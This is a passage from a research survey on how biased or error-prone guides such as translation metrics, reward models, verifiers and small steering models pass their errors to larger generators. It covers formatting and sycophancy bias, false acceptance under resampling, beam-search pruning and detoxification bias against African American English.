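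One of the Chinese sentences meant that a seller had not shipped an item yet and could do so in the afternoon. The system, guided by MetricX or XCOMET-XXL, returned a fluent English sentence saying that the seller did not have the item in stock. Both metrics gave it an excellent score, but the human rater marked a serious accuracy error. The averages for some kinds of text show the same trade of accuracy for fluency. In Chinese user reviews, choosing with MetricX reduced the penalty for clumsy English from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for inaccuracy from 1.23 to 2.36. MetricX doesn't use the source sentence when it compares candidates, and Kovacs and colleagues suggest that it can therefore choose a fluent mistake if enough other candidates repeat it.

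Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues think the generators may have changed since then. Older systems often wrote awkward sentences, so selecting with a metric that rewarded fluency improved their translations a lot. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and the raters even preferred them to the professional reference translations. With little fluency left to gain, the metric's mistakes about accuracy mattered more. If that is right, a guide can become harmful without changing, because the generator no longer needs its help but is still affected by its errors. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the study used only one generator.

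Combining metrics worked better. In the most successful version, each metric ranked the 128 candidates and the system chose the one with the best average rank. The metrics included neural ones and older ones that count matching words. People rated the system's choices significantly better than greedy decoding's overall, and the best of all those tested in five of the six language pairs. In the seller example, CometKiwi 23 XXL and COMET-22 both gave the false sentence a low score, which helped keep it out. Averaging ranks cancels errors that differ between metrics, but not an error that most of them share.

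More recently, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated many more candidates, 1,024 per sentence, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose among them with COMET-22 or CometKiwi 22, which each have about half a billion parameters, so the guides were clearly smaller than the generators they steered. For one generator, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the rest continued to improve.

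Scores rose most on sentences where the generator was least certain of its next word. The correlation between uncertainty and gain was 0.57 to 0.69 when COMET-22 was used both to choose and to score the candidates, and 0.35 to 0.43 when CometKiwi 22 was used to choose and COMET-22 to score. A generator produces more varied candidates when it is uncertain, so a guide's errors can probably affect the choice most on these sentences. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measured gains in score, not inherited errors, and they caution that gains on the guiding metric may not carry over fully to other metrics.

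### Lists and bold type in chat replies

Chat replies rarely have a single correct answer, which makes errors hard to count, but their formatting is easy to count. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took replies containing bold text, a list or a similar feature, removed only that feature, and had several models choose the better version. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of pairs, and three reward models with 8 billion parameters did so in 77.5%, 95.5% and 98%. Another model, with 7 billion parameters, chose it in only 37.5%.

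The model at 77.5% was a retrained version of the one at 95.5%. Its developers wanted to remove several other biases and did not address formatting. After retraining, the preference for bold text fell, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Formatting can also outweigh content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a problem about the length of a shadow and preferred the more rigorous one. After Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other solution in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead.

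To test how little data could create such a bias, they first removed every example containing bold text or a list, which left about 71,600 pairs of replies. A reward model trained on these pairs preferred lists 51% of the time, which is close to neutral, and bold text 57.5% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the better reply had a list or bold text. Roughly 500 list pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the preference for lists to 77.5%, and the same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold text to 88%. Doubling the share of list pairs to 1.4% raised the preference for lists only to 79.5%.

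Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n readily exploits these preferences, because candidates differ more easily in format than in content quality. The best-of-two formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If 30% of a generator's replies contain a list, a guide that picks the list in 51% of mixed pairs leaves the share at about 30%, and one that picks it in 77.5% raises the share to about 42%. With two candidates, the real effect of the 500 pairs would probably be smaller, since the 77.5% figure comes from replies that were otherwise identical and real candidates also differ in content. The effect could be larger with more candidates.

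They also tested whether training passes on the bias. A chat model with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3, wrote five replies to each prompt. The reward model picked the best and worst, and training made the chat model more likely to write replies like the best and less likely to write ones like the worst. The reward model was a version of the same Llama model, so the two were the same size. Llama already used bold text and lists often, and training increased both. Bold text increased more when the reward model had been trained on extra bold examples.

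The effect was stronger when the chat model kept writing new replies for the reward model to judge during training. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it used the favoured formats about as much as a model trained once on all 60,000, and further rounds took it well beyond that. By each new round, the chat model has already moved towards the reward model's preference, so the reward model chooses among replies with more lists and bold text.

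### Changing only the guide's last step

A planted bias shows what a known error can do. Researchers can also remove a bias that a reward model had when it was released and see which outputs change. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *BIASREDUCER* by altering only the last step of the reward model's calculation.

A typical reward model turns a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers, h, and then computes the score as a weighted sum:

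r = w · h + b

The weights w make up the reward head. As a much simplified example, suppose h has only two numbers. The first rises with correctness and has a weight of 2, and the second rises with length and has a weight of 1. Setting the second weight to zero would remove the reward for length and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

In a real model no single number stands for length. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to recognise seven features in h, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature they found the direction C in which h tends to move when the feature increases, and then took away part of the reward head's weight in that direction:

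w′ = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

Setting λ to zero changes nothing, and setting it to one stops the reward head from responding to movement along C. But better replies may also lie partly along C, because thorough replies are often long. Liu and colleagues therefore chose, for each feature, the λ that changed the scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount. For each new set of replies, the method then picked the features that most affected the scores.

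One of the reward models they edited was a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral. They tested it on 1,000 pairs of real chatbot replies in which people had preferred the shorter reply and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. The original model agreed with people on only 20.3% of the pairs, and the edited model agreed on 56.1%. The 20.3% shows a strong bias, but it is a poor measure of the model's overall accuracy because the test includes only pairs where favoring long, formatted replies gives the wrong answer.

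Liu and colleagues then used the original and edited reward models as guides for two generators, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Each generator wrote 16, 64 or 256 replies to a prompt, and both guides chose from the same replies. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in the choice, judged the results. The edited guide chose less verbose and less sycophantic replies of comparable quality.

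This design isolates the guide better than the translation studies do. The candidates were identical, so neither the generator nor random sampling could explain the difference. It is still an imperfect test of a single bias, because the edit could change how the guide responds to several features at once and might disturb useful signals. The guide was also larger than either generator, although it was based on an older model than Qwen3 and may not have been more capable.

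The two reward models also served as guides in reinforcement learning, with these results:

| Generator | Stage | Quality, 1–10 | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original guide | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited guide | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
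| | Original guide | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited guide | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the original guide made Qwen3's replies 57 words longer on average, compared with 11 words for the edited guide. About four-fifths of the added length depended on the part of the reward head that the edit removed, and in Claude's judgment the extra words did not improve the replies. With Llama 3.2, training with the edited guide made replies shorter than they were before training. The edit may have gone too far and created a slight preference for brevity, or training without the original bias may have removed padding that Llama already wrote. The quality score hardly differed between the two guides, so the shorter replies don't appear to be much worse.

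### When the guide is not biased

One result from Zhang and colleagues is hard to explain simply as bias passing from guide to generator. The reward model trained without any bold text or lists was almost neutral about lists, choosing them 51% of the time, yet the chat model it guided also came to use more lists. The reward model's mild preference for bold text may be part of the reason, since bold text and lists often appear together. Llama's replies with lists may also have been better on average than its replies without them.

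*Alignment Tampering* (2026) concerns this situation, in which even an unbiased guide amplifies a generator's bias because the bias is correlated with quality.

Suppose a generator recommends one brand of running shoe in 20% of its answers about training for a race, and these happen to be its better answers. A guide that has no view on shoes and judges only the quality of the advice might then pick the answer with the brand in 75% of pairs where only one answer recommends it. Choosing the better of two answers would raise the brand's share from 20% to 28%. If the developer trained the generator to imitate the chosen answers, and the difference in quality persisted, a second round would raise the share to 38% and a third to 50%.

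The guide has more than doubled the recommendations compared with the unguided generator. But inheritance is measured against an unbiased guide, and this guide is already unbiased, so none of the increase counts. Replacing or editing the reward model would not help unless the new version penalised the brand. The developer would have to break the link between quality and the brand in the generator's own answers, for example by adding equally good answers that name other brands or none.

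## Does search find the wrong answers that a verifier accepts?

A reranker always returns an answer from a fixed pool, but a verifier can reject every candidate. The system can then resample, which means drawing more answers from the generator until the verifier accepts one. Given enough computing power, a generator that is right one time in fifty will eventually produce a right answer, but the system stops at the first answer the verifier accepts, which may be wrong.

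### The accuracy of accepted answers

Let a be the generator's accuracy on a problem, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability at, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − a)f. Therefore

accuracy of accepted answers = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). If 20% of attempts are right (a = 0.2), a thousand attempts contain 200 right answers, of which 180 pass, and 800 wrong ones, of which 80 pass. The accuracy of accepted answers is 180/260, or 69%. On a harder problem, where 2% of attempts are right (a = 0.02), 18 right answers and 98 wrong ones pass, and the accuracy is only 16%.

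More sampling doesn't change either figure. The generator starts over after each rejection, so the answer that passes is a random draw from all the answers that would pass. Extra attempts only make it more likely that some answer passes.

Even on the hard problem, the verifier raises accuracy from 2% to 16%, but it can also make one kind of error far more common. Suppose the wrong answers it accepts all share one flaw, such as an overlooked special case, that it never detects. The flaw then appears in 9.8% of the generator's answers but in 84% of the accepted ones, because resampling has removed the other errors. Checking each answer several times would reduce random mistakes, but it wouldn't remove this blind spot.

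### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances limit what resampling can achieve, whatever the computing budget. They studied HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the results. They used the original tests as the verifier and extended versions, with many more tests, to decide which programs were really correct. The verifier was therefore an incomplete set of fixed tests, not a model weaker than the generators.

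One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A generated program did this but also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Models that were less accurate on a single attempt also had a smaller share of correct programs among those that passed. For many of the weaker models, this share was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so resampling could never bring them up to GPT-4o's level. The formula predicts some of this pattern even if f is the same for every model, because a lower value of a means that more of the accepted answers are wrong. However, f may also change with the generator's strength.

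Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts to allow when a wrong program is worse than none. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models compared. Fewer than 10 attempts were often best, although some models benefited from many more when the penalty was low.

The best limit on attempts is finite because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks usually pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. A simplified model in the paper uses figures for Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard, and that 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard tasks are correct. It also assumes that the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, 84% of programs accepted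 on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

With no limit on attempts, the same system would end with correct programs for 72% of tasks, up from 56% after one attempt, and wrong programs for 28%, up from 11%. Resampling can therefore help someone who will test the program again before using it, but harm someone who won't.

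### Pruning partial solutions

Resampling is inefficient for long problems. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. Only about one solution in a thousand is right. If a verifier checks finished solutions and accepts 90% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.1), just under 1% of the solutions it accepts will be right. If the verifier could judge single steps equally well, the system could redraw each step until the verifier accepted it. Each accepted step would then be right 90% of the time, and all ten would be right 35% of the time.

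*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result that doesn't depend on the size of either model. If a learned verifier seldom accepts wrong steps, it can turn a generator with a small chance of producing a correct next step into a system that rarely returns a wrong solution.

Many systems, including Zhou and colleagues' method, use beam search, which keeps only the best-scoring partial solutions at each step. Beam search can therefore discard every path that would have led to a right answer.

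Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and each verifier started as a copy of its generator, so the two were the same size. One type of verifier judged whether the latest step was correct, and the other predicted whether a partial solution would end in the right answer. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

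With a single finished solution, search was usually ahead. On school arithmetic, search guided by step correctness led by more than 20 percentage points at one solution but was behind at 16. On the harder MATH competition problems, search guided by predicted success fell behind at four solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. With DeepSeekMath, this deficit at 32 solutions was 3 points on the easiest MATH level and 24 points on the hardest. The deficit on the hardest level grew to 33 points when training left those problems out.

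Yu and colleagues examined why searches failed when the verifier kept eight of 64 partial solutions at each step. In 77–89% of the failures, the verifier at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. They completed each partial solution 4 or 16 times and judged that it could lead to the right answer if any completion did. A partial solution that contained an error but reached the right answer by luck would also pass this test, so some of the rejections counted against the verifier may have been reasonable.

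Coverage also favours repeated sampling, because 32 varied attempts are more likely to include a right answer than 32 similar ones. But a user who wants one answer still needs a way to choose among the attempts. The experiment is good evidence that verifiers discard correct solutions, but it doesn't show that repeated sampling would give the user a better final answer.

### Why a wider search can do worse

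Even random errors in the scores can make a wider search worse, because the highest of many noisy scores is often one that noise has inflated. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a pool with one right candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The right candidate is better by Δ on the verifier's scale, and the noise in each score has standard deviation σ. In a large pool, luck raises the best-scoring wrong candidate by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest pool for which the model predicts that search will help:

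n = 1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ and about 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search. But the model includes only one right candidate, however large the pool. Real pools usually contain more right candidates as they grow, so the true limit may be higher.

In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter step verifier guided three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Keeping four paths raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over no search. When they ranked steps by the generator's own confidence instead, accuracy barely changed for one generator and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. They never kept more than four paths, so they didn't test whether a wider search with the step verifier would eventually make results worse.

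*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a decline. Its main generator had 1.5 billion parameters and its verifiers had 7 billion, so the guide was the larger model. The step verifier was trained on competition mathematics. When it guided search on small samples of other problems, results began to get worse at about five paths for olympiad mathematics and three for science questions.

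The full results show how much the choice of verifier matters:

| Method | MATH | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no guide | 70.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Beam search, predicted success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Random acceptance and a vote | 81.1% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% |

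In the three subjects outside mathematics, search guided by step correctness did worse than the generator alone. With the same generator and search procedure, a verifier that predicted success produced a gain. The loss is therefore an inherited error, caused by a guide larger than its generator. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that restating a problem or listing its conditions can be a correct step that makes no progress. A verifier that scores only correctness has a blind spot for such steps.

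The last row shows the method they propose. It accepts each candidate step at random, with a probability that rises with both verifiers' scores, then takes a vote among five finished solutions. The method approximates the reweighting rule used in reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the verifiers' scores as the reward. Because low-scoring steps sometimes survive, a verifier's mistake is less likely to eliminate every good path.

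### Right answers from wrong reasoning

So far a correct answer has meant a correct final result. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also had people check the reasoning. They use "false positive" to mean a correct answer with flawed reasoning, not a wrong answer that a verifier accepts. In one example, a solution assumed a function's values at three points without justification and still reached the correct answer.

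Their verifiers were about as large as the generators. A 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among solutions from models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter step verifier guided searches by models with 7 and 8 billion. Accuracy generally rose with the number of solutions, n. The automatic check compared only final answers, and at every n it gave a higher accuracy than checking by hand. Flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems.

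The persistent gap shows that search didn't filter out flawed reasoning, but it doesn't show that search added any. The standard was strict, since the annotators counted a missing justification as a flaw. Even so, a model trained on solutions with the right final answer will also learn from some bad arguments.

### Rejecting unusual correct answers

Balcan and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because later steps build on the wrong step, whereas a rejection may only require another attempt. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly says that false acceptances permanently limit accuracy in best-of-n, while drawing more samples fully makes up for false rejections.

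The formula shows that more samples make up for false rejections only if f is zero. Otherwise, each time the verifier rejects a correct answer, the next sample may be a wrong one that it accepts. With a = 0.2 and f = 0.1, halving t from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the accuracy of accepted answers from 69% to 53%.

The damage can be much greater when the correct answers are unusual. Suppose a verifier learned from textbook proofs and rejects any proof that uses an unfamiliar method. If every correct proof of some theorem uses such a method, t is zero for that theorem and any proof the verifier accepts is wrong. The verifier's average t over many theorems could still be 0.95. Stroebl and colleagues mention that a verifier could reject every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

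Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between rejecting correct proofs and accepting wrong ones in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They deliberately used fairly weak language models, including gpt-oss-120b, to judge proofs that included frontier models' wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. They set each verifier's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of correct proofs. When gpt-oss-120b voted 16 times on each proof, it caught only 38.4% of the wrong ones. More votes helped little, which suggests that most of the remaining mistakes were systematic.

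Checking proofs in two stages worked better than voting. The model first proposes possible errors in each part of a proof, then checks whether each one is real and serious. This caught 70.4% of the wrong proofs, and 89.6% after extra training on the second stage. If 2% of submitted proofs were correct, a human reviewer would have to read about 33 accepted proofs to find a correct one with voting, 16 with the two-stage method and 6 after the extra training.

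These figures may be too favourable, because the correct Putnam proofs were official solutions and the wrong ones came from AI models, so a verifier could have told them apart partly by style. On research-level proofs that people had labelled as right or wrong, the three methods caught 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3% of the wrong ones.

### When verifiers help

Despite these limits, a moderate amount of search with a verifier often helps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that choosing among several solutions raised accuracy from 23.5% to 33.0% on a set of software repairs and from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In two tests of AI agents, the verifier chose among possible next actions, and success rose steadily as the number of options grew from one to nine, gaining 7.0 percentage points in one test and 4.5 in the other. These results support verification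 in general but are not specific evidence for weak guides.

When a model samples many answers, taking the most common one sometimes works better than letting a verifier choose. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), three generators, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers apiece to medical exam questions. In five of six comparisons, letting a verifier trained on medical reasoning pick the answer did worse than taking the most common one.

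Formal proof checkers come closest to removing the ceiling. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, so f is almost zero and nearly every accepted proof is valid, even when the generator rarely succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and counted a solution only if Lean accepted it. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and produced no accepted proof for the rest, so nobody had to sort through plausible but wrong proofs.

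Verification in ordinary language leaves much more work for people. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used Google's Gemini to examine 700 conjectures. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an AI system screened the results before human experts judged them. The experts counted 13 conjectures as addressed, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature.

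A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone has to translate each conjecture into Lean, and a mistake in the translation can make the formal statement much easier to prove. A search over many conjectures would be especially likely to solve the ones with such mistakes.

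## What happens when a small model adjusts a larger model's word choices?

A guide can also change the probability of each possible next word before the system picks one. Its influence is then not limited by a pool of candidates, whereas a verifier can only accept or reject what the generator has written.

Most methods of this kind multiply the generator's probability for each word by a factor from the guide:

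new probability ∝ generator's probability × (guide's factor)^λ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula uses it because the system then rescales the results to add up to one. The guidance weight λ sets how strongly the guide changes the larger model's word choices, and at zero the guide has no effect. The formula is the reweighting rule from reinforcement learning, applied one word at a time.

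The factor for each word can come from a small classifier that estimates how likely the text is to have some property, such as being inoffensive, if it continues with that word. It can also come from a reward model trained to score single words, or it can be the word's probability under a small tuned model divided by its probability under the same model before tuning.

### What the ratio cancels

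Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reply can start only with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "Great", as in "Great question!" The small model wrongly favours "Sydney" before and after tuning. Tuning has taught it to flatter users.

| First word | Generator alone | Small model, untuned | Small model, tuned | Ratio | Generator, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 80% | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 53% |
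| Sydney | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 7% |
| Great | 10% | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40% |

Both small models give Sydney three times the probability of Canberra, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same for both cities. The generator therefore still gives Canberra eight times the probability of Sydney. But the ratio does include the effects of tuning, both intended and accidental. The flattery came from tuning, so it passes to the generator, and the share of replies that start with "Great" rises from 10% to 40%. With λ at 2, it would reach 80%.

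Multiplying by the tuned model's probabilities without dividing by the untuned model's would pass on both errors. Canberra, the right answer, would get 47% and Sydney 18%, so Canberra would be less than three times as likely as Sydney, down from eight times as likely in the generator alone.

The cancellation is exact only if tuning keeps the probabilities of the two cities in the same proportion. If tuning had made Sydney even more likely relative to Canberra, the generator would have moved towards Sydney too. The ratio also does not depend on how rare a word is. A word that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% during tuning gets a factor of ten, just like one that rises from 5% to 50%, although the first change may be mostly noise. A confident generator has some protection, however. If the generator had given "Great" a probability of 0.1%, guidance with λ at 1 would have raised that only to 0.6%.

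### Small guides for generators of up to 70 billion parameters

Zhou and colleagues compared their weak-to-strong search, which ranks partial replies by the same ratio, with the word-by-word version, emulated fine-tuning. In both methods, errors shared by the two small models cancel out. In one set of tests, a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models steered generators of up to 8 billion parameters. The word-by-word method, at its best guidance weight, was better at making film reviews positive, a task where replacing single words, such as "hate" with "love", helps a lot. The search was better at summarising. When pairs of 7-billion-parameter models steered larger chat models, the word-by-word method mostly produced results between those of the weak and strong models. The small pair may have pulled the generator towards its own level, but win rates can't show which of the pair's faults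 the generator picked up.

In the review and summary tests, the reward model that produced the training preferences also graded the results. It would have penalised some inherited errors, but the average score combined those penalties with the gains. GPT-4 Turbo judged the chat replies, with a correction for its preference for long ones. Zhou and colleagues left the method's possible failure modes to future work.

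In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to act as a reward model. It scores a reply by adding up the log probabilities it assigns to the reply's words, and it is trained to give higher scores to replies that people preferred. During generation, the system multiplies the generator's probability for each possible next word by the reward model's probability raised to a chosen power. Xu and colleagues prove that a reward model of this form can express any preferences that an ordinary one can.

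GenARM doesn't divide by an untuned model. Its reward model starts as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter language model, and limited training may leave many of its original errors in place. The generator could then inherit them, as with Sydney. With unlimited preference data, the missing division might not matter, because training could replace the reward model's original tendencies with people's preferences.

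One such reward model guided generators with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters from the Tulu 2 family. With the largest, it achieved more than 70% of the improvement in win rate that came from tuning that generator directly. Another experiment used 7-billion-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to guide a 65-billion-parameter generator. The evaluations compared replies automatically, with GPT-4 as the judge in several cases. They did not count factual errors or test for a particular bias, so a generator could have inherited some of the small model's mistakes and still won more comparisons.

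The comparison with an older method, ARGS, does show a guide making the output worse. ARGS uses a reward model trained on complete replies to score unfinished ones, and its longer replies often turned into gibberish. The unguided generators didn't have this problem, so the likely cause is that the guide was scoring unfinished text, which it had not been trained to score.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) made the ratio method easier to use by combining models' predictions byte by byte, so the models no longer need the same vocabulary. Two 1-billion-parameter models, one tuned and one untuned, steered an untuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The steered Llama consistently did better than either the untuned Llama alone or the small tuned model. Again, this comparison measures overall performance and not inherited errors.

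### Detoxification and dialect

The most direct evidence of inherited bias comes from GPT-2, an old family of models that is tiny by current standards. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested ways to stop a language model from writing insults, slurs and threats. One method, GeDi, combined the word probabilities of GPT-2 medium with those of GPT-2 small, which is about a third of the size. The researchers had trained the small model on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

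They then measured how well the guided model predicted harmless tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that actually appear:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on. If the model gives the words of a two-word text probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the text's perplexity is 8, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

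Without guidance, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on tweets in White-aligned English, a gap that came from the generator's own bias. As the guidance weight increased, the ratio rose to nearly 400. The generator and the tweets stayed the same, so the guide must have caused the increase.

Another method, PPLM, used a small classifier that read the generator's internal activity and steered the generator away from toxic text. The classifier could only judge toxicity, so it was much less capable than the generator, though it relied on the generator for its input. With PPLM, the generator's perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

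A high perplexity means the model would rarely write such text, but it doesn't show what the model writes instead. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare guided and unguided continuations. All the methods reduced toxicity. More than 80% of the raters found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than the unguided model's. Guided text was consistently worse for prompts in African American English, with the largest drop in relevance. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation for relevance only half as often on these prompts as on the White-aligned ones. Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, but the ratings show that readers noticed the effect and that it wasn't just an artifact of measuring perplexity.

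Xu and colleagues attribute this bias to the guide's training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so a model trained on these labels can learn to treat a dialect or the name of a group as a sign of abuse. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test a guide trained on corrected labels. The guide was also trained on comments rather than tweets, and tweets in African American English may have differed more from its training data than other tweets did.

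The guide's small size was probably not the main problem. Training the generator further on comments labelled as harmless, without a guide, also raised perplexity disproportionately. A larger guide trained on the same labels might have learned the same bias.

### A larger model and a less sensitive measure

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers used Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, to remove documents from the training data, then trained new models on the rest. The guide here influenced what the models learned, not their individual word choices.

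Before filtering, the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, so its perplexity was about 2.1 times as high on the African American English tweets. Filtering increased the loss more on those tweets. The original model also had almost the same loss on text about female and male actors, 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering the loss was higher on text about female actors.

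The human ratings were more reassuring than in the GPT-2 study. Filtering and the other methods barely changed how grammatical, comprehensible or consistent the text was. The raters found similar levels of toxicity in continuations of tweets in the two dialects, whereas Perspective API rated continuations of the African American English tweets as more toxic. After strong detoxification, the classifier still rated some outputs as very likely toxic, but the raters found most of these harmless. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept reducing this score would partly be training the model to avoid that word.

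Welbl and colleagues also prove that a filter that judges whole texts can introduce a large bias while barely raising the loss per word, which is the log of perplexity. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per word by more than −ln(ε)/n for a text of n words. Suppose half of a model's 100-word biographies are about women, and a filter keeps all of those about men but only a quarter of those about women. The share about women falls from 50% to 20%, but the loss on them rises by only about 0.009 per word. A small rise in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a filter is fair. Word-by-word guidance can have a much larger effect on perplexity because it can penalise every word.

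### What is known about current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 perplexity test with a small guide and a current large generator. More recent studies show that potential guides still have related biases. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4 percentage points less accurately when a program had translated the texts into African American English. All 17 gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of replies, even when the prompt was in African American English.

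The translations may explain part of this, because people who knew the dialect had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural. On pairs written by people, the results were mixed, and slightly more reward models favoured African American English than favoured mainstream English. Mire and colleagues measured only the reward models' scores and did not use the models to guide a generator. Such guidance would change the dialect of a generator's output only if the generator already sometimes wrote in African American English.

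Specialised safety models have similar problems. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are built to detect unsafe requests to chatbots. They wrongly flagged 26% to 61% of harmless English sentences that resembled hate speech, such as replies condemning a slur. Within one family, the 0.6-billion-parameter model flagged 41% and the 8-billion-parameter model flagged 26%, so the weaker model was more biased against such sentences. The examples were deliberately difficult, and the guard models were not designed to judge hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software.

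In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) used a guide word by word, but the guide was not a weak model. GPT-4o-mini judged each word for fairness and fluency while steering three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, as well as itself. Fairness scores improved least for stereotypes about class and disability. Raheem suspects that GPT-4o-mini had learned less about these from its training data and so was worse at spotting them. If so, the steered models inherited its blind spot. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final text, with no human check, so it may have missed problems there too.

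One example shows how a guide's fairness standard can become a bias. The prompt described nurses looking to a new lead surgeon of unstated gender. Without guidance, GPT-4o-mini continued with "him" and got a fairness score of 0.30. After the judge's criticism, it continued with "her" and scored 1.00. But nothing in the prompt makes "her" more accurate than "him". If the judge scored every such sentence this way, guidance would replace a bias toward "him" with a bias toward "her".

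Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* that demographic skews in preference data pass through reward models into the models they train. They also prove that fairness constraints on a reward model carry over to the trained model.

### Advice that a generator can ignore

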